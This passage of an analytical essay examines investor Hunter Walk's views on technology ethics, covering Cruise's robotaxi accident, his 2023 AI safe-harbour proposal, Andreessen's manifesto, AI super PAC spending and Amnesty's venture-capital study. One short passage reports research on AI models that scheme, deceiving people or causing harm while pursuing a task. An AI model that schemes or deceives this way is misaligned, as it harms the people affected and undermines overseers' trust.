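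The reply is weak as statistics, because patients often die in cancer trials and their deaths count against the drug only if more die with it than without it. The comparison is more useful on consent. A trial patient signs a form and may benefit from the drug, while a pedestrian hasn't agreed to the risk and may never ride in a robotaxi. Pedestrians haven't agreed to human drivers either, and the people who would die during a delay haven't agreed to wait. But a company that tests on public roads earns the profit while strangers bear part of the risk, and it has most of the information about how large that risk is.

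Cruise shows how badly that can go. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. A person would probably have stopped, but the robotaxi dragged the victim 20 feet as it rolled to the kerb. Cruise paid a settlement of roughly $10 million, and GM closed the company in December 2024.

People disagree about what ended Cruise. In Harvard Law School's *Regulating driverless cars*, a speaker named Miller says that California revoked the company's licence and that "one incident killed them". Miller contrasts this with the 40,000 road deaths that Americans accept every year. If Miller is right, Cruise was held to the emotional standard Walk feared in 2017. But California regulators also fined Cruise because they concluded that it had been less than truthful about the accident. A critic in Scientific American linked its trouble with regulators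 to Silicon Valley's habit of "moving fast and breaking things".

The lack of candour matters more to Walk's argument than the accident. A regulator can tolerate some deaths for the sake of progress only if the company reports them honestly, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the cars are improving. In June 2026 Walk complained again that people hold self-driving cars to a much stricter standard than human drivers, which he said "always drives me crazy". He limited his sympathy to well-intentioned people who want to make something better but can't make it perfect, and excluded those who think they never have to listen to regulators or the public. He did not say which group he thought Cruise belonged to.

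### A temporary safe harbour

Walk had proposed a similar bargain for AI models. In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on "giant" AI systems. Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023) treated the letter as part of a growing "technopanic". In *Instead of Asking AI Companies to 'SLOW DOWN' We Should Encourage Them*, Walk (2023) thought it "perfectly reasonable" to suggest that the industry slow down, but he wanted the government to hurry up instead and create a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions.

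For 12 months, developers would be safe from legal liability if they let anyone check whether a website was in a model's training data, gave researchers anonymized samples of users' prompts, kept documented procedures for handling violations of their terms, and gave auditors a way to measure the quality of results. Companies would also be safe from copyright claims unless they were "knowingly, willfully and exclusively" exploiting particular sources. Startups and researchers without a public model, or with fewer than about 100,000 prompts a day, would only have to act in good faith. After a year, the government could extend the arrangement, change it or replace it with general regulation.

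Walk based his proposal on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects websites from copyright claims over what their users upload. He credits the law with making his career possible. The comparison is looser than he suggests, because YouTube hosts other people's videos, while an AI company's own product generates the text or image that causes the harm. Because of the word "exclusively", the proposal would also protect a developer who knowingly copied a newspaper's archive along with much other material. Its exemption for small companies would cover many of the startups that a seed investor funds.

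The proposal asks for real disclosure, and Walk wanted it to lead to common standards. In another post that spring, he accepted that the industry's bigger structural problems need "*some* regulation", though his main suggestion was that large technology companies answer the phone when customers need help.

### Spam, scheming and larger dangers

Walk is most specific about a harm he experiences himself, automated cold email. For years he tried to answer every first cold email, especially from founders, and at least one led to a very good investment for Homebrew. In 2026 he wrote that he might have to stop because of automated pitches that praise blog posts he never wrote. He called this a digital tragedy of the commons, in which each sender gains a little by sending more, but together they ruin cold email for people who write with care. He worried that a filter would discard honest messages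 too, and wondered about scoring senders by reputation.

This is close to Philip Rosedale's prediction, in an essay Walk had praised the previous summer, that AI messages will make open, anonymous services unusable. Both remedies disadvantage the people Walk used to help, because an unknown founder with no contacts has no reputation to score.

Walk's comments on more dangerous behaviour are much shorter. In August 2025 he linked to a Bloomberg article by Garrison Lovely on AI models that scheme, and described models that cause harm while pursuing a task or trying to win. He compared this to the old worry that an AI might ensure peace by killing all humans, but said researchers now had real data and "hopefully lower stakes". Around New Year 2026 he wondered whether AI would excite him or "freak me out as an existential risk" if he were 20 years younger, but he was writing about careers in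 technology.

Neither remark covers how an investor should treat a company whose models deceive people. His 2023 proposal doesn't either, since none of its four conditions would require a developer to test for deception before releasing a model.

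## Accelerationist investors, advocates of formal checks, and where Walk differs

Accelerationist investors believe that faster technological progress does the most good and that most restraints on it do harm. Human rights campaigners want every venture firm to investigate whom a company might hurt before investing in it, and to publish the findings. Walk agrees with the accelerationists about self-driving cars and with the campaigners that investors should answer for what they fund, but he hasn't adopted either position as a general rule for choosing investments.

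### The case for speed

Andreessen (2023) says in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "everything good is downstream" of economic growth. He lists three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resources have limits, so he concludes that only technology can keep raising living standards indefinitely.

Andreessen argues that markets turn technology into welfare without anyone needing good intentions, because a sale happens only if buyer and seller both gain. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of the value it produces. The other 98% goes to the rest of society, so Andreessen calls innovation philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio".

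If he is right, a company that earns $2 million from a new technology has typically created $98 million in benefits for everyone else. Its profit is then already good evidence that the world is better off, which makes half of Walk's value and merit test redundant.

That inference fails for the companies Walk's test is meant to catch. Nordhaus's figure is an average, so it is weak evidence about any one app, and the argument about willing buyers and sellers does not account for effects on anyone else. Suppose a product earns its maker $2 million, benefits its customers by $98 million and costs bystanders $150 million. Society is $50 million worse off, even though the maker is profitable and its customers are happy. Andreessen trusts markets to discipline bad sellers because buyers stop coming, but the people Secret's users gossiped about could not discipline it that way because they were not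 buying anything from it.

Andreessen thinks AI could prevent many common causes of death, including car crashes and pandemics, so he argues that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls the deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". The argument has some force, because people are easy to ignore when nobody can name them, and nobody can name the people a missing technology would have saved. His best example is nuclear power, whose slow spread he blames on the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe.

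The word "any" is much too strong, though. Slowing a technology causes more deaths than it prevents only if the technology would have saved more people in that time than it killed, and the manifesto includes no estimate of how many people AI might kill.

Andreessen goes on to name the manifesto's enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. He describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology under names such as "tech ethics", "social responsibility", "risk management" and "trust and safety". The last is the industry's term for dealing with abuse on a platform. In 2014, Walk defended AdSense and Second Life by pointing to people who did that kind of work. He doesn't seem to have published a reply to the manifesto, so any comparison must rely on what he wrote about other subjects.

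The economist Joshua Gans replied that technological progress needs people who are pessimistic about a technology's prospects to challenge it. He thinks a society of techno-optimists would probably be one of "technological frustration". Gans is mainly concerned with doubts about a technology's usefulness, but an employee who reports that a product hurts people also gives its makers something to fix.

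### Andreessen from 2014 to the 2026 midterms

Nine years before the manifesto, Andreessen tweeted that investors should ask whether the social software they fund is morally worthy. A month earlier, in *On a Mission*, Andreessen (2014) wrote that his firm avoids "mercenary" companies that cut corners and drop their ideals to make a business work in the short term. His reason was at least partly commercial, since he thought founders with a mission produce the big winners.

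Andreessen's two positions can be reconciled, since in 2014 he was asking individuals to examine their own choices and in 2023 he was attacking movements that he thinks hold everyone back. But his emphasis has clearly reversed. He once told investors to ask a moral question that returns could not answer, and he later included several common terms for that kind of questioning in a list of enemies. His firm still promotes the 2023 essay, and on 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode in which he discusses the essay with his co-founder.

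By then both founders were paying for a political campaign with similar aims. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in spring 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). That brought their contributions to $25 million each, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

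The network gained little from its spending. In June it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline," won the race.

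Most of the network's other general election spending went to safe seats, so its overall win rate means little. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

It is less clear that voters were rejecting the accelerationists' ideas. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won that night in several states long considered out of reach, so Graham might well have lost without the network's help.

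By Gage's count, the accelerationists' side was also outspent in the federal races, with $27.9 million against $44.4 million from groups that favour AI safety or are hostile to the industry. Public First, a network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million on Bores alone, but he lost.

Hashim expects the election to make a strict federal AI law much more likely, perhaps with mandatory testing of the most powerful models. Such a law would bind the companies that build AI, but the campaigners want investors to have duties too.

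### The case for formal checks

Their case is based on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which ask companies to avoid causing harm and to try to prevent harm linked to them through their business relationships. Owning a minority stake can count as such a relationship, so a venture firm has responsibilities even towards people hurt by a company it doesn't control. To meet these responsibilities, the firm needs to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for likely harms before investing, acting on what it finds and reporting publicly.

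Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023), written with the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, looked for evidence that investors do this. The researchers took the ten largest venture firms that had backed at least one generative AI company, and added the startup accelerators Techstars and Y Combinator. They scored each on four things:

- a public commitment to responsible investment in technology
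- a published policy
- checks before investing
- help for companies afterwards

For each, they asked one question about responsible technology in general and one about human rights specifically. A firm could earn two points per question, or 16 in all.

Nine of the twelve scored zero, including Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Techstars scored 12, Insight Partners 8 and General Catalyst 6. Only Techstars said it checked for human rights problems when choosing companies. An earlier Amnesty study, from 2021, covered 53 firms and accelerators. It found one whose process might meet the UN standard, and no evidence of any human rights checks at 44.

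These scores measure what firms publish. Amnesty International wrote to all twelve in May 2023 and again that November, but none replied, so the researchers could use only public documents. They acknowledge that a firm may run checks it doesn't disclose. The scoring is also somewhat loose. General Catalyst got a point for considering responsible technology before it invests, although the note beside the score says the firm had disclosed nothing about whether it does so.

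A high score could be just as misleading. General Catalyst and Insight Partners each earned their policy point by signing voluntary AI commitments, under which investors agree to make "reasonable efforts" to encourage good practice and to consult the commitments when they assess a startup. A firm could do all this and still fund every company it wanted. The study is good evidence that large investors rarely promise to check for harm, but it can't show whether those that do promise make better choices.

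Homebrew was too small to be included in the sample. It would probably have scored a point or two out of 16 for writing publicly that it wants founders who think about their effect on the world. It could not have earned most of the points, because Walk's test doesn't mention human rights and he has published no formal procedure.

### What an investor can foresee at the start

Formal checks are only useful if there is something to find, and a seed investor often has little to examine beyond a founder and a plan. Andreessen's manifesto favours testing ideas in practice and leaving decisions to the people closest to them, which suggests that an investor should fund the company and see what happens. Startups also change course, as Graphite's founders did when they gave up a product that customers were already using. Any study of that product's effects would soon have been out of date.

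But investors can often foresee the kind of harm even when they can't foresee the details. Amnesty International lists risks of generative AI including the use of personal data without consent, biased results, false information and the impersonation of real people. An investor can ask a founder about each of them before a product exists. In 2021, Walk similarly wanted mental health startups to plan for moving their patients elsewhere if the company failed. Asking Shield AI directly where it was heading might have told an investor a lot.

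Techstars, which backs very young companies, got the highest score in the study. An early investor can evidently publish a policy and say that it runs checks, though the score doesn't show that Techstars predicted any particular harm.

The next steps Amnesty International recommends are harder for small investors. It wants venture firms to write a commitment to human rights into the term sheet, the document that sets out the terms of an investment, and then to monitor the company and sell their stake if they can't prevent serious harm. The lead investor usually negotiates the term sheet, and Homebrew now has much less say over the terms because it writes smaller cheques. Selling is also a weak remedy, because shares in a young private company are hard to sell and the buyer may care less about the harm.

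### Conscience or an outside standard

The campaigners' standard has one clear advantage over Walk's, because neither the founder nor the investor gets to choose it. An investor can't easily explain away a privacy violation that a published policy requires the firm to look for. But investors would still need to use judgment. An investor applying the standard to Shield AI would have to ask who buys the drones and whom they help to kill, and two careful people could still disagree about whether to arm Ukraine.

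Andreessen rejects central standards on principle. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that useful knowledge is scattered among the people closest to each transaction and that a distant authority cannot collect it. Walk's approach is closer to Andreessen's than to Amnesty's, since he lets each investor decide and asks only that they have some "redlines". But he disagrees with Andreessen that demand for a product proves it is good. Homebrew avoids gambling startups even though many people want to gamble.

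Walk accepts outside checks on companies that make products, as his 2023 safe harbour proposal for AI developers showed. He therefore seems comfortable with rules for developers while leaving investors to their own conscience. There is a fair argument for treating the two differently, because a small shareholder doesn't control the product as a developer does. The weakness is that seed investors decide before there is anything to audit, and by the time an auditor arrives the company may have millions of users.

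Charles Hudson's firm, Precursor, handles the problem by ruling out whole categories in advance. This is still a private choice, but it guards against the investor's own enthusiasm, because a partner who has ruled out a category can't be talked into one especially appealing company. It also saves founders a wasted pitch. But the approach is crude, because it turns away decent companies in bad categories and would not screen out harmful companies in respectable ones, where most AI startups are likely to be.

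### Whether refusing changes anything

An accelerationist could grant all of this and reply that refusing is pointless because somebody else will invest. Whether it is pointless depends on how many others refuse. Suppose a founder pitches 30 investors, including Walk, and needs only one to say yes. Walk declines, and each of the other 29 independently declines with probability *p*. All 29 decline with probability *p*²⁹, so the company gets its money with probability 1 − *p*²⁹. It would certainly have gotten the money if Walk had invested, so his refusal lowers its chance of funding by *p*²⁹, as shown in the last column.

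| Chance that each of the others declines | Chance the company is still funded | Reduction due to Walk's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 95% | 77% | 23 points |
| 99% | 25% | 75 points |

A shared norm against funding a company does much more than one investor's refusal. When nine in ten investors object, a single refusal hardly matters, but when 99 in 100 do, the company usually goes unfunded. The table also shows that a refusal counts for more as the norm gets stronger, because each investor is then more likely to be the founder's last chance. This makes a strong norm fragile, because one investor who ignores it can undo everyone else's restraint. A patient founder can also keep pitching. If 100 other investors each decline 99% of the time, the company still has a 63% chance of being funded.

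The calculation assumes that investors decide independently, but they talk to one another, face similar fee incentives and, as Walk complains, chase the same companies. Suppose that half of all disputed startups look bad enough that each investor declines 99% of the time, while the other half look better and each investor declines 81% of the time. The average is still 90%, but the first group is funded 25% of the time and the second almost always, so about 62% are funded overall, not 95%. In the extreme case, all 29 investors copy a single leader who declines 90% of the time, and only 10% of the companies are funded.

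Imitation can therefore make refusal much more powerful when the investors refusing are the ones others copy. It can also weaken refusal, when one famous firm invests and the rest hurry to join. Secret raised $25 million after Andreessen's public criticism, so even a prominent investor's disapproval may not spread. Early rejections delayed Shield AI but didn't stop it.

Amnesty International wants limited partners, who supply venture firms' money, to back only firms that have a human rights policy and proper checks. It also wants governments to require this of public pension funds and university endowments. The best practical argument for this approach is that a large pension fund that adopted the rule would influence many venture firms at once, whereas Walk can decide only for Homebrew. The rule would not reach Homebrew, because the firm no longer raises money from limited partners.

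Walk refuses because he doesn't want to profit from a company he can't defend, or to be a half-hearted partner to its founder. Both reasons hold even if the company raises its money elsewhere the next morning. But he can't claim that refusing makes the people who would be hurt much safer unless many other investors refuse too.

### Speed, with conditions

Walk sounds most like an accelerationist when he writes about self-driving cars. He has urged regulators to accept more deaths now so that safer cars arrive sooner. Andreessen counts car crashes among the deaths that AI could prevent. Both men think the public notices the victims of a new machine but forgets the people who die while the machine is delayed.

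They seem to disagree about what the company owes in return. Dave Karpf, a critic of the manifesto, applied its line about murder to Cruise's accident and the company's lack of candour afterwards. He was "pretty confident" that Andreessen would fault the company but think the regulators were doing much worse by slowing the technology down. Karpf was guessing, and Andreessen may never have said this. But it follows fairly naturally from the manifesto, which treats delay as deadly and makes no exception for companies that hide their accidents. Walk does make an exception, at least in principle, because his sympathy doesn't extend to builders who ignore regulators.

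Walk and Andreessen also differed over the proposed pause in AI development. In spring 2023 Walk found the idea reasonable, though it wasn't his first choice. Six months later Andreessen compared the results of such a slowdown to murder. Leading the Future's donors would probably have welcomed the year of legal protection that Walk proposed for AI developers, but they might have been less keen on the disclosures he wanted in return.
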